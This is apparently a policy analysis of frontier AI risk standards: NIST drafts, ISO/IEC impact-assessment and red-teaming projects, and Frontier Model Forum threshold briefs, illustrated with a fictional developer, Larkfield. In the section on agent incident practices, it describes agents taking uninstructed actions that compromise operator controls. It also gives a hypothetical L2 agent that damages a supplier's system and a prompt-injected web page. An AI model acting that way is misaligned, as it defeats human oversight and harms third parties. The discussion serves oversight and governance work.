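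The draft of AI 800-2 is already cited abroad. A best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), posted on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, refers evaluators to it for the special difficulties of testing agents. The document also refers them to METR's protocol.

NIST is also testing models itself, in a new programme that scores them on data their developers haven't seen. This prevents a model from doing well because it learned the answers in training. Participation is voluntary, and NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases. NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results because the first version has few datasets and tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

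### Monitoring, zero drafts and uplift

AI 800-4 is about monitoring AI systems after deployment. It is probably the NIST report that ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* described as an examination of barriers to monitoring. If so, it describes the problem rather than giving developers practices to follow. AI 800-1 already advises developers to monitor for misuse, so a clear account of why monitoring is hard would help explain how much they can achieve by doing it.

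NIST has a separate process for texts that it wants to become standards. It writes a preliminary standard, called a "zero draft", with outside contributors, makes it as complete as it can, and then hands it to private-sector standards bodies. NIST began trying out this approach in 2025, and testing was one of the first subjects. In May 2026 it gave the testing draft to a new task group in its AI consortium, which had more than 280 members, including companies and universities. NIST says the group's job is to provide tools for judging whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use.

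A zero draft could save a standards committee much of the work of writing a first text, but the text must still go through votes, and NIST does not control what the committee changes. The draft's subject is also broader than frontier model risk, and a chatbot that meets its design requirements can still help someone plan an attack.

At the same time, NIST dropped the word "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute Consortium and said the consortium would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. NIST also restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security. It is hard to tell how much these changes affected the work because, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted, NIST had not published records of the consortium's earlier meetings, goals or results.

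The newest text, and the closest in subject to AI 800-1, is an initial public draft on how to evaluate uplift. CAISSI released it on 24 November 2026, with comments open until 22 February 2027, and NIST announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies bear directly on marginal risk, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said in its comments on AI 800-1 that it wanted to extend them.

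The uplift draft's number, SP 2400-801, may indicate what will happen to AI 800-1. Earlier in November, NIST (2026) had issued a draft update of its guide to attacks on machine learning as SP 2400-102. The previous edition was NIST AI 100-2. If NIST is renumbering its whole AI series in the same way, AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801, which could mean that the uplift draft will replace the misuse guidance. The number could also simply be the first in a new sequence, and NIST doesn't seem to have said which. A replacement would be much narrower, because measuring uplift is only part of one of the seven objectives in AI 800-1.

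### Ten practices for agents that act without instruction

NIST returned to risk management in October 2026, this time for the risk that AI agents do not act as intended or authorised. On 16 October, CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices to help frontier developers prevent, prepare for and respond quickly to such incidents during training and evaluation. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

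The practices follow the stages of an incident:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of staff and the organisation |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking that the monitoring works |
| Respond | Keeping and analysing evidence; stopping the activity |
| Recover | Checking controls before the agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinating with those affected; notifying the government; informing the public |

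NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident", which earlier American guidance did not. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures the operator has set to limit the task or keep it under human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

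The agencies distinguish a control incident, which an AI system causes, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. A control incident can also involve no hacking, such as when an agent makes a payment nobody authorised.

This covers much of what AI 800-1 leaves out. Suppose a Larkfield engineer gives a new version of L2 a routine test, and the agent breaks its rules and damages a supplier's system. This is a control incident, but it falls outside AI 800-1 because no one has misused the model. If a criminal had hidden instructions in a web page telling the agent to cause the damage, the agencies would count the action as instructed, so it would not be a control incident and would be closer to misuse. The 2023 definition of a dual-use foundation model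 included models that evade human control, but the government had no finished guidance on how to respond to such evasion until October.

The weak point in the definition is the word "significant". The agencies say that severity depends on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems. They advise each organisation to set its own criteria and scoring, and they list severity scores among the areas for future work. So two companies could experience the same event and only one of them might call it an incident. Developers also decide for themselves when to start a training run, evaluation or deployment. They should assess the risks first and go ahead only when their leaders are satisfied, as the National Law Review noted. This is similar to the threshold practice in the first draft of AI 800-1, which also left the company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

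The agencies consulted a fairly small circle. According to *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon's (2026) slides for a NIST workshop, the work began with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for including AI incidents in existing government and business response plans. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities, standards organisations and civil society attended the workshop on 14 May 2026. Members of Task Group 8 in NIST's consortium, which deals with agents, then gave feedback on the practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies apparently published no draft before releasing the text as version 1.0.

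It is not clear how much the task group contributed. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST's November report on the workshop still described convening the group as a plan. NIST may have written that part months earlier, or it may have collected comments from members before the group met. Outsiders also cannot compare the comments with the text, which they could do for AI 800-1.

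An open comment period might have brought in the people these incidents harm. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga complained that the agencies had written for the laboratories. Four laboratories had disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half of the cases had reached an outside party. He also objected that the definition leaves out actions caused by an adversary. His company sells security services to potential victims, so he has a commercial interest, but his complaint about the audience is fair. Under the reporting practices, developers should contact those affected, but an affected company gets little advice about what to do next.

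His complaint about the definition is less convincing, because separating actions that someone ordered from those nobody ordered helps investigators look for the right cause. The victim needs help in both cases, but that is a reason to write guidance for victims rather than to merge the categories.

### Politics or science?

NIST has said little about why it moved from managing misuse risk to measuring models, so most of the evidence is indirect. For example, NIST tends to finish documents that adapt an established method and leave others in draft.

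| Text | Subject | Form in which NIST last issued it | What it builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1 | Risks of generative AI | Final, July 2024 | AI Risk Management Framework |
| SP 800-218A | Secure development of models | Final, July 2024 | Secure software guidance |
| AI 800-1 | Misuse risk | Second draft, January 2025 | No earlier NIST text on the subject |
| AI 800-2 | Running benchmarks | First draft, January 2026 | The centre's experience of testing models |
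| AI 800-3 | Statistics of benchmarks | Published, February 2026 | Established statistical methods |
| Ten incident practices | Agents acting without instruction | Version 1.0, October 2026 | Cybersecurity guidance on incidents |
| SP 2400-801 | Uplift | First draft, November 2026 | Research on uplift studies |

This favours the scientific explanation, though the sample is small and there was less to settle in AI 800-3, a research report that gives no guidance on managing risk. The recent drafts have also had much less time than AI 800-1.

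There were also scientific reasons for the choice of new subjects. In 2024 academics and companies both told the U.S. AI Safety Institute that estimates of misuse risk were unreliable. Abbate and Lekas, writing for SIIA, praised the institute for admitting that the link between a measured capability and the risk of harm was unclear. Work on benchmarks, statistics and uplift addresses that gap. The move towards measurement had already begun by the second draft of AI 800-1, which came out before the change of president and which added an appendix on evaluation and dropped the threshold practice.

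Weak methods for measuring risk do not explain why NIST stopped work on AI 800-1. Much of the draft's advice on protecting models from theft, responding to misuse and publishing reports does not depend on a precise estimate of risk, so NIST could have finished those parts and marked the rest as provisional. All five organisations that published comments on the second draft supported it, and NIST has not published a technical argument for leaving it unfinished.

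In October 2026, NIST staff and a colleague from MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, set out ten principles for identifying AI agents and controlling what they may do. NIST acknowledged that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. The footnote in AI 800-1 about objectives that may be hard to achieve is a similar acknowledgement.

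Political priorities fit the timing better than immature science does. The president revoked the order behind the draft, the centre's description of its work no longer included the word "mitigation", and the AI Action Plan led NIST to turn the consortium towards measurement and adoption. The plan also called for work on incidents, and NIST had ten practices ready five months after its first workshop on the subject, even though there was no agreed severity scale. Older cybersecurity guidance made that easier, which limits the comparison, but the case still shows that the centre could write about risk management despite immature science when the White House wanted it to.

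A lack of staff may have slowed all of the centre's work, but it still found people to work on benchmarks, incidents and uplift while AI 800-1 was pending. The centre most likely chose its new work for scientific reasons but left AI 800-1 behind for political ones.

NIST may yet return to misuse in SP 800-61, its main guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents. It plans to update the document, and MeriTalk reported that the agency is considering a second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. That part would help organisations respond after someone had misused a model. Advice on whether to release a model would remain in the January 2025 draft.

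## Do the ISO/IEC impact-assessment and risk standards reach frontier model risk?

Although NIST's misuse guidance stayed in draft, SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, has published a management-system standard (ISO/IEC 42001), guidance on risk management (ISO/IEC 23894) and guidance on impact assessment (ISO/IEC 42005). A frontier developer can use all three to organise its work, but none of them explains how to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, or what level of risk is unacceptable. SC 42 has started projects on red teaming and generative AI that come closer to these questions, but they are at an early stage or deal with AI in general.

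### How the three texts fit together

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. It is the only one of the three standards that an auditor can certify a company against, as the other two are guidance. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025) presents all three as parts of one system, along with ISO/IEC 38507, a standard for governing bodies.

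Risk management in the ISO tradition begins with the organisation's own objectives, while an impact assessment begins with the people an AI system may affect. The organisation then uses the results of the assessment in its risk management.

The harm a model does to others can be much larger than the cost to its developer. Larkfield, the fictional developer of the L2 model, found after release that extortion gangs were using L2 to cause about $23 million a year in added losses. If no victim could trace an attack back to L2, the cost to Larkfield might be close to zero. A company that looked only at risks to itself could miss this harm completely, and an impact assessment is meant to prevent that.

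### What an assessment records

ISO/IEC 42005 is 39 pages long and has two main parts, one on setting up a process for impact assessments and one on documenting each assessment.

| Question | What the organisation documents |
|---|---|
| What is the system? | Its purpose, functions and capabilities; intended and unintended uses; data; algorithms and models |
| Where will it run? | The places and languages, and the complexity and constraints of the setting |
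| Whom does it affect? | People it affects directly, and other interested parties |
| What could happen? | Benefits and harms, including those from failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| What will the organisation do about it? | Measures to address the harms and benefits |

An interested party is anyone who can affect or be affected by a decision or activity, or who believes they are affected by it. A company that loses money to a gang therefore counts, even if nobody at the company has ever used L2.

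The organisation decides when to carry out assessments and how thorough to make them. It should consider a new one when it changes the system's users, data, type or performance, or when the law or the setting changes, and it should finish the new assessment before making the change. It may start with a short assessment to decide whether a full one is necessary. If it reserves full assessments for "high-risk" systems, it should write down its definition of high risk.

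ISO and IEC list several factors that can shape the process, including the organisation's risk appetite and the "competitive landscape". Larkfield could cite a rival's release to justify a quicker assessment. The list also includes law and ethics but doesn't indicate how much weight each factor should get.

### From public enquiry to publication

The British Standards Institution published the draft for comment on 1 February 2024 as *BS EN ISO/IEC 42005* (2024). In April, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 proposed 42005 as a "horizontal" document, one that many committees or sectors can use (*Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). ISO/IEC (2024) registered the final text for formal approval on 18 October, and ISO/IEC (2025) published the standard on 28 May 2025.

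At least two phrases changed before publication. The enquiry draft (ISO/IEC, 2024) described the scope as a system's "intended and foreseeable applications", while the published scope has only "foreseeable applications". That makes little difference, since a company can foresee the uses it intends.

The other change could matter more for frontier models. The final draft of January 2025, which still shows editors' corrections, has two versions of one heading, "Actual and potential impacts" and "Actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts". The published edition uses the second. A pandemic that began with a chatbot's help is a potential impact of a model, but a developer could argue that it is not a reasonably foreseeable one. The committee had already submitted its final text by then, so an editor probably made the change for consistency, without meaning to narrow anything.

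Outsiders can't check this because they can see only part of the record. Stages, dates and scopes are free to read, and some drafts are for sale, but ISO gives access to SC 42's working documents only to people with a user account. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all ongoing projects of the European committee on AI standards are confidential, though each standard goes to a public enquiry before adoption.

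India's national standards body has posted the resolutions of two SC 42 meetings. They list which countries objected to a decision but not why. For example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) shows that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States objected to holding a vote on a specification for assessing the reliability of AI systems. The project went ahead anyway. The three countries may have thought the science was too weak or that the work duplicated another project, or they may have had other reasons.

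### Assessing a system and assessing a model

An AI system does a job for someone, and a model is a component that many systems can share. In a draft amendment, the committee defines an "AI model" as a model used in an AI system (ISO/IEC, 2025). Under a literal reading, L2 would not have been an "AI model" until Larkfield had built an AI system with it.

A dental clinic using L2 in a chatbot that books appointments could fill in every part of an impact assessment, but Larkfield would struggle to do the same for L2 itself.

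| Part of the assessment | The clinic's chatbot | L2 itself |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Book and change appointments | Whatever customers want text, code or computer tasks for |
| Intended users | Patients and receptionists | Anyone with an account, and other companies' software |
| Unintended uses | Asking for a diagnosis, and a few others | An open list that runs from cheating on homework to extortion |
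| Setting | One website, one country, two languages | Most countries, and products that nobody has built yet |
| People directly affected | Patients and staff | Largely unknown, including victims of misuse |
| Main harms | Missed appointments, leaked health records | Small errors, the harms in Larkfield's three threat profiles, and others its staff didn't think of |

Larkfield can still use 42005 to assess its own chat service, which is a system with users and safeguards. It can also use 42005 to describe L2's training and data to its customers, because the standard has sections on the models inside a system and how their developers made them. ISO and IEC list "model provider" among the roles an organisation might describe when it defines the scope of an assessment.

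But Larkfield can't work out the total risk from L2 by leaving the assessments to its customers. Suppose 500 companies build products on L2, and each finds a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will cause serious harm through its product in a given year. Each company might reasonably accept that. If the chances are independent, the probability of serious harm through at least one product that year is about 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). No customer has the information or the duty to do this calculation. ISO and IEC advise an organisation to consider a single assessment for interconnected AI systems, but these products have only L2 in common.

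Testing the model does not replace assessing the system either. L2 could show no dangerous skills in any test, and the clinic's chatbot could still give a patient bad advice about an infection. A system assessor needs to know what is likely to happen to particular people in a particular setting, while a model assessor needs to know the most a determined person could get out of the model in any setting.

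### Misuse, testing and thresholds

ISO/IEC 42005 covers misuse, but its definition comes from product safety. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the developer or provider didn't intend, but which "can result from readily predictable behaviour of intended users". A note lists the elderly, children and people with disabilities as examples of users to consider. The definition works well for cases such as a child mistaking a chatbot for a doctor.

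The category of intended users works badly for an extortion gang. The gang's members are arguably intended users if Larkfield designed L2 for the general public, but not if it designed L2 for law-abiding businesses. A foreign intelligence service that steals the weights isn't an intended user under either description.

The broader term "unintended use" means any use the system was not designed for, so it covers both the gang and the spies. A conscientious assessor could therefore record all three of Larkfield's threat profiles under that heading, but another could cite the definition of misuse to justify leaving them out of the misuse section.

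No clause or annex of 42005 covers testing for dangerous capabilities. The section on capabilities is part of the system description, so Larkfield could write there that L2 produces decent software and handles multi-step computer tasks. It could add the results of its uplift study, but 42005 doesn't advise, as NIST AI 800-1 does, on how to choose such tests, get a model's best performance, and interpret the results.

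ISO/IEC 42005 has a clause on thresholds, but the thresholds classify uses rather than capabilities. The law firm CMS explains in *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* that organisations should set criteria for identifying high-risk, sensitive or restricted uses, along with procedures for escalating and approving them. A sensitive use is one that can have a significant adverse impact on people. Larkfield might decide that security testing is sensitive and that a senior manager must approve each customer who wants L2 for it, but it would still not have decided what test result would keep L2 off the market. ISO and IEC could hardly have set that figure, because the standard also has to work for organisations such as dental clinics.

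The advice on reassessment also works better for changes the organisation makes itself than for changes outsiders make. Larkfield should reassess L2 before giving it new tools or training it further. But it had no advance notice when the gang began splitting its jobs across dozens of accounts. For changes like that, the organisation has to rely on its own monitoring and review.

### New projects on generative AI and red teaming

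In mid-2026, no title on ISO's list of SC 42 standards and projects contained the word "general-purpose", "foundation" or "frontier". Five projects come closest to the subject.

| Project | Subject | Type of document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25568 | Addressing risks in generative AI systems | Technical Specification | Draft in the approval stage |
| 42119-7 | Red teaming | Technical Specification | Registered April 2025, at the preparatory stage |
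| 42119-8 | Testing generative AI that takes and produces text | Technical Specification | At the preparatory stage, with a working group draft |
| 25870 | What data an AI incident report should contain | International Standard | Registered, at the preparatory stage |
| 26200 | Evaluation and governance of large language models | Proposed as an International Standard | Back at the preliminary stage, January 2026 |

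Three of the five are Technical Specifications, the type that ISO and IEC use for subjects that are still developing. Two more parts of the testing series, an overview and a text on verification and validation, are also Technical Specifications. ISO and IEC published the overview in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025) and had a final draft of the verification and validation text (ISO/IEC, 2026).

The guidance on generative AI risks is the furthest along of the five. ISO/IEC describe it as covering the sources of risk, the people at risk, and ways to analyse and control the risks over a system's life. It would probably be more useful to Larkfield than 23894 because it deals with the kind of AI Larkfield makes, though it is still about systems.

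ISO/IEC (2025) intend the red-teaming document to be "technology-agnostic" and to cover every type of AI system. It will cover planning, running and reporting a red-team exercise. Agreement on what a report should contain would make reports easier to compare. But a document that applies equally to chatbots and factory robots is unlikely to detail what a virologist should try on a language model. The work has also been slow. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a notice from the German standards body, still lists it as an approved work item without a committee draft.

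Of the five documents, the one on text systems is the most relevant to testing frontier models. Singapore proposed it, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). The proposal describes current methods as fragmented, "with little consistency in how to conduct them", and says that industry, including model developers, increasingly wants standard ones. It also cites the joint tests that government AI safety institutes ran in late 2024 and early 2025.

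The ISO/IEC proposal would limit red teaming to attacks through prompts, which apparently leaves out misuse by someone who downloads a model and retrains it. It would also set no quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts. If L2's safeguards failed on 1 harmful prompt in 200, a tester who tried 50 prompts would have about a 22% chance of seeing any failure (1 − 0.995⁵⁰), while one who tried 1,000 would have about a 99% chance. The tester would choose the number of prompts, and that choice could determine whether the safeguards look sound. The right number depends on how rare and how serious the failure is, so leaving it open is understandable, but the document should at least require testers to report how many prompts they used and what failure rate they could have missed.

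The language-model project would have left out most of the models that worry people, although its title suggests otherwise. Its proposed scope excluded proprietary models and concentrated on open ones, while companies keep the weights of most frontier models private. The scope was also very wide, covering ethics, security, interoperability and several industries. Voting on the proposal closed on 9 December 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), and by 27 January 2026 ISO/IEC had listed it as a preliminary item again (ISO/IEC, 2026). Most likely it failed to win enough votes or experts in that form, but no reason appears in either notice.

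SC 42 is also working on a framework for describing the methods and capabilities of AI systems, which ISO/IEC have sent to national bodies for the enquiry vote. If it passes, companies would have a common way to describe what a system can do, but not to measure it. In October 2024 the committee supported a nine-month extension, to April 2027, over the United Kingdom's objection.

### The first layer, and what a certificate proves

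The argument for starting with general process standards is good. Most organisations that use AI are more like the clinic than like Larkfield, and they first need someone in charge, a list of the people affected, and a habit of reassessing when something changes. Larkfield needs these things too, because its threat profiles are useless if nobody is responsible for acting on them. A process also lasts longer than a test, because a company will still need to decide who approves a release long after today's benchmarks are out of date.

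General standards can also be used alongside specialist ones. ISO/IEC 42005 has an annex on combining an AI impact assessment with others, such as privacy and human rights assessments. Larkfield could add a misuse assessment based on NIST's draft in the same way, without waiting for SC 42.

A 42001 certificate can suggest more assurance than it gives, because the auditor examines how Larkfield manages its AI work. Larkfield could have a written process, follow it on schedule, apply its own definition of "high risk" to L2, conclude that L2 falls below it, and keep all the records. The auditor could then find nothing wrong even if L2 could attack a hospital's network. Standards for certification are also moving faster than those for testing. SC 42 has already published requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. By mid-2026, a guide to designing conformity schemes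 for AI systems had reached the enquiry stage, while work on red teaming was still at the preparatory stage.

People sometimes mistake an assessment process for a guarantee of safety. *Why consider AI system impact assessments*, an article by the British trade association techUK, describes ISO/IEC 42005 as a set of guidelines for evaluating the effects of AI, "thereby ensuring the outputs of deployed AI systems are safe". ISO and IEC make a much weaker claim, that organisations can assure people they have "appropriately considered" the impacts. techUK's wording may just be careless, since the article also says ISO/IEC 23894 is about managing bias, when it is about managing risk. But a hospital buying software or a legislator in a hurry could make the same mistake.

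Quality-management certificates have the same limit as 42001, and experienced buyers know it, but those buyers can usually inspect the product as well. A hospital that buys a service built on L2 has no practical way to test whether L2 can plan a cyberattack, so it has more reason to rely on the certificate.

There are so few frontier developers that comparing the incident records of certified and uncertified ones would prove little for years about whether certification makes models safer. In the meantime, certification bodies could state on each certificate, at almost no cost, that the auditor examined the company's management and did not test its models.

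## What have industry and academic groups written down?

In January 2025, NIST dropped the request that developers set risk thresholds from its second draft on misuse risk. Three weeks later, an association of the largest AI developers called thresholds "an essential element" of safety frameworks. A safety framework is a document in which a company states, before it builds a model, which capabilities would be too dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. The companies' own guidance is therefore stricter on thresholds than the government's, though each company still sets its own.

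### Who writes the Forum's texts

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started an association, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still the only members in June 2026, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony by the forum's executive director to a House subcommittee.

As of 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* required a firm to show that it could build or deploy frontier models at scale and that its safety reviews could delay or suspend a release. The firm also had to promise funding for at least three years. These conditions explain why the group is small. Larkfield, the fictional developer of the L2 model, might qualify if it could afford to, but universities, customers and consumer groups could not.

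Experts from the member firms supply most of the Frontier Model Forum's material through interviews and workshops, and the Forum often consults outside specialists. Experts review its texts on cyber threats before publication because the texts could help attackers, according to the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*.

Outsiders can send comments to the Frontier Model Forum, but mostly after publication and by email. The Forum has invited comments until 21 December 2026 on the preliminary rating method in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, and will review them "in consultation with our members". The Forum's *Publications* lists the letters it has sent to government agencies, including one on the first draft of AI 800-1, but none it has received.

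By the end of July 2026, that list had 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports. Eight of the 18 briefs have "early", "emerging" or "preliminary" in their titles, including three of the six from 2026. The list includes no second edition of any of them.

### Early practices and shared vocabulary, 2024

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* came out on 31 July 2024, five days after NIST's first draft. The Forum said researchers had started to agree on some practices, such as consulting specialists, varying the wording of prompts, and testing both the model and the finished product. It called this "preliminary thinking" and warned that evaluators had little scientific consensus to draw on. It favoured measuring marginal risk in many cases but left the choice to the evaluator. Its most useful idea was to publish some of a test's questions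 and hide the rest, so that outsiders could judge the test but future models could not learn all the answers.

In November the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* reported "a preliminary consensus among member firms" on five parts of a framework: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models, reducing risks, and governing the process. Firms should explain why they chose their thresholds and commit to act if a model crosses one and they have no effective safeguards. Every framework published by then included such a commitment.

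The Forum worded that commitment more loosely in the main text than in the summary table. In the main text, a firm takes "appropriate action such as" restricting development and public release. In the table, it commits to pausing one or the other.

The phrase "as appropriate" also lets firms decide how much to disclose about their assessments and what outside oversight to accept. The Forum gave three example testing intervals, every twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in capability, but did not choose between them. Over a 36-fold increase, a firm would test five times if it tested at every doubling, but only twice if it tested at every sixfold increase.

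The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from December 2024, gave members shared names for their tests. A maximal capability evaluation looks for the most a model can do before the developer adds safeguards. A safeguard evaluation measures what harmful capability remains once they are in place. Larkfield's red-team exercise with L2's safeguards on was a safeguard evaluation, and its study with 40 volunteers was an uplift study, which the Forum lists separately. The Forum left the depth and frequency of testing to later briefs. Its companion brief on biology, published the same day, drew on outside biologists as well as member experts and claimed only a "preliminary consensus".

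### Four kinds of threshold

The brief that followed NIST's second draft was the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published on 7 February 2025. It distinguishes four kinds of threshold, and Larkfield could write one of each for L2:

| Kind | Larkfield's version | Advantage, according to the Forum | Drawback, according to the Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: how much computation went into training | More tests for any model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Easy to measure | Misses small dangerous models and catches large harmless ones |
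| Risk: how likely and how severe the harm is | No more than $30 million a year in added losses | Most direct link to the effect on society | Nobody can yet estimate it reliably |
| Capability: what the model can do without safeguards | Gangs would need fewer than 77 hours per attack | Closer to risk than compute is, and easier to measure than risk | Can miss how people will use the system |
| Outcome: a harm the developer must prevent, with scenarios leading to it | L2 must not enable a kind of attack that gangs could not otherwise carry out | Suits capabilities that have good and bad uses | None given |

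The Forum recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter. It thinks risk thresholds could be the best basis for decisions if risk estimates improve. It notes that aviation regulators can limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail, whereas AI has no comparable history. Capability thresholds are therefore a compromise, and most frameworks already used them.

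This is close to what Schuett and colleagues told NIST in 2024. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Forum cites a risk-threshold paper that Schuett co-wrote. Still, the companies accepted an argument from researchers with no commercial stake.

The compromise postpones the question of what risk is unacceptable. The Forum defines a capability threshold as the point at which a model without safeguards may pose an unacceptable risk, so whoever sets the threshold must already have some view on that question. Larkfield started from $30 million to reach its 77 hours. A company that started from the capability would have made the same judgement about risk without writing it down. The Forum also left open how to decide that a model has crossed a threshold and how to combine different kinds of threshold.

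### How members test for dangerous capabilities

In early 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published two texts on AI and biology. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposed three tiers for sharing test results, because publishing every result could draw attention to ways of misusing AI. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* reported an "emerging industry consensus" on a core biosafety threshold.

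The most practical text is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from April 2025. It describes three types of assessment, which a developer can use in order of cost:

1. **Relative capability assessment.** The developer compares the new model with one that it has already judged safe, mostly on automated benchmarks. This takes days.
2. **Bottleneck assessment.** Experts name the skills whose absence stops people from causing harm, and the developer tests whether the model supplies them. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks.
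3. **Threat simulation assessment.** People work through a safe imitation of a large part of an attack, with and without the model.

If experts thought that slow research on victims was the main thing holding back extortion gangs, Larkfield would run a bottleneck assessment of L2's research skills. A poor result would clear L2 for that threat, provided the experts had identified the right bottleneck. A simulation doesn't depend on that assumption, but it is so expensive that the Forum suggests running simulations only occasionally, to measure the risk from AI generally, and applying the results to representative models. A developer could then release a model based partly on a study of a different one.

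Firms decide which type to use, how much training compute exempts a model from assessment, and whether to preregister a test, which means recording the method and scoring before seeing any results. The Forum says that preregistration prevents testers from adjusting the criteria afterwards, but that it may sometimes be undesirable because testers often discover flaws in a new method while using it. That is a poor reason for having no plan, because firms could let testers amend the plan and record each change, as medical researchers do.

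The Forum acknowledged that researchers had no established way to estimate real-world risk from even a realistic simulation. It also said the report gives no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to need more safeguards, so members had agreed to use capability thresholds without yet agreeing on how to set them.

### Two thresholds and six baselines

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* compared the six members' frameworks, which generally had two thresholds in sequence. The first, an enabling capability threshold, marks the point at which a model could contribute to extreme harm without more safeguards. The second, an acceptable deployment or training threshold, sets the standard that safeguards must meet before deployment or training can go ahead.

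Consensus was emerging on three risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. Each Forum member's framework included at least two of them. Seven months earlier, in November 2024, the Forum had seen no broad agreement on risks beyond the first two.

These frameworks cover much less than NIST's draft. They address catastrophes, which the Forum describes as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, though it notes that developers have no standard figure. The extortion gangs in Larkfield's first threat profile cause $300 million of losses a year in total. Even if L2 doubled that, the harm would fall far short of the Forum's description, so a company that followed only the Forum's texts could leave the gangs out of its framework.

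The members agreed least on the baseline. The Forum described their positions at the time like this:

| Company | What it compares a new model with | Can a rival's conduct change its safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline, when it first assesses a model without safeguards | Yes, but it promises to stay more cautious than the rival and to argue for regulation |
| OpenAI | What rivals have already released, when it adjusts safeguards | Yes, if it confirms that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, announces the change and stays more protective |
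| Google | Other widely available models, when it adjusts security levels | Yes. Adopting its own protocols may depend on whether others do |
| Microsoft | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | The Forum mentions no such provision |
| Meta | Existing tools, including other frontier models | The Forum mentions no such provision |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | The Forum mentions no such provision |

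The choice of baseline changed Larkfield's forecast of the losses from L2 fourfold. The Frontier Model Forum noted that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful company if its rivals are careless, and that companies may be unable to keep to one without industry-wide or international standards. A moving baseline, it said, allows "risk creep", in which many small increases add up. The Forum suggested that each developer could match the current level of safeguards across the industry and share enough information for others to check. That would stop one company from falling behind the rest, but safeguards could still weaken across the whole industry.

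Three of the six firms had reserved the right to relax or reconsider some safeguards because of what others did. The strongest commercial argument for a real standard is that a rule applying to everyone would remove most of that excuse.

The Forum did not try to say how much risk is acceptable. It wrote that the answer requires "inclusive public discourse", diverse views and suitable governance.

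### From mitigations to agents

The Forum published technical reports on mitigations on 30 June 2025 and on third-party assessments on 4 August. Its April report had left out both subjects, and in June it still listed methods for proving that mitigations work as unfinished work. A further brief in July, on preventing biological misuse, was another "preliminary taxonomy".

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* noted that every member's framework now named advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But the Forum said it was challenging to set thresholds for these threats, judge whether a model had crossed one, and develop mitigations. Its other 2026 briefs covered newer problems, including incident reporting in May, the security of AI agents in June, and agents that use biological design tools in July. NIST also turned to agents and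 incidents that year.

### The Berkeley profile

In January 2025, Barrett, Newman, Nonnecke and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a new edition of their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI and Foundation Models*. A profile adapts a general framework to a particular use. This one builds on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk, and is mainly for developers of the largest models.

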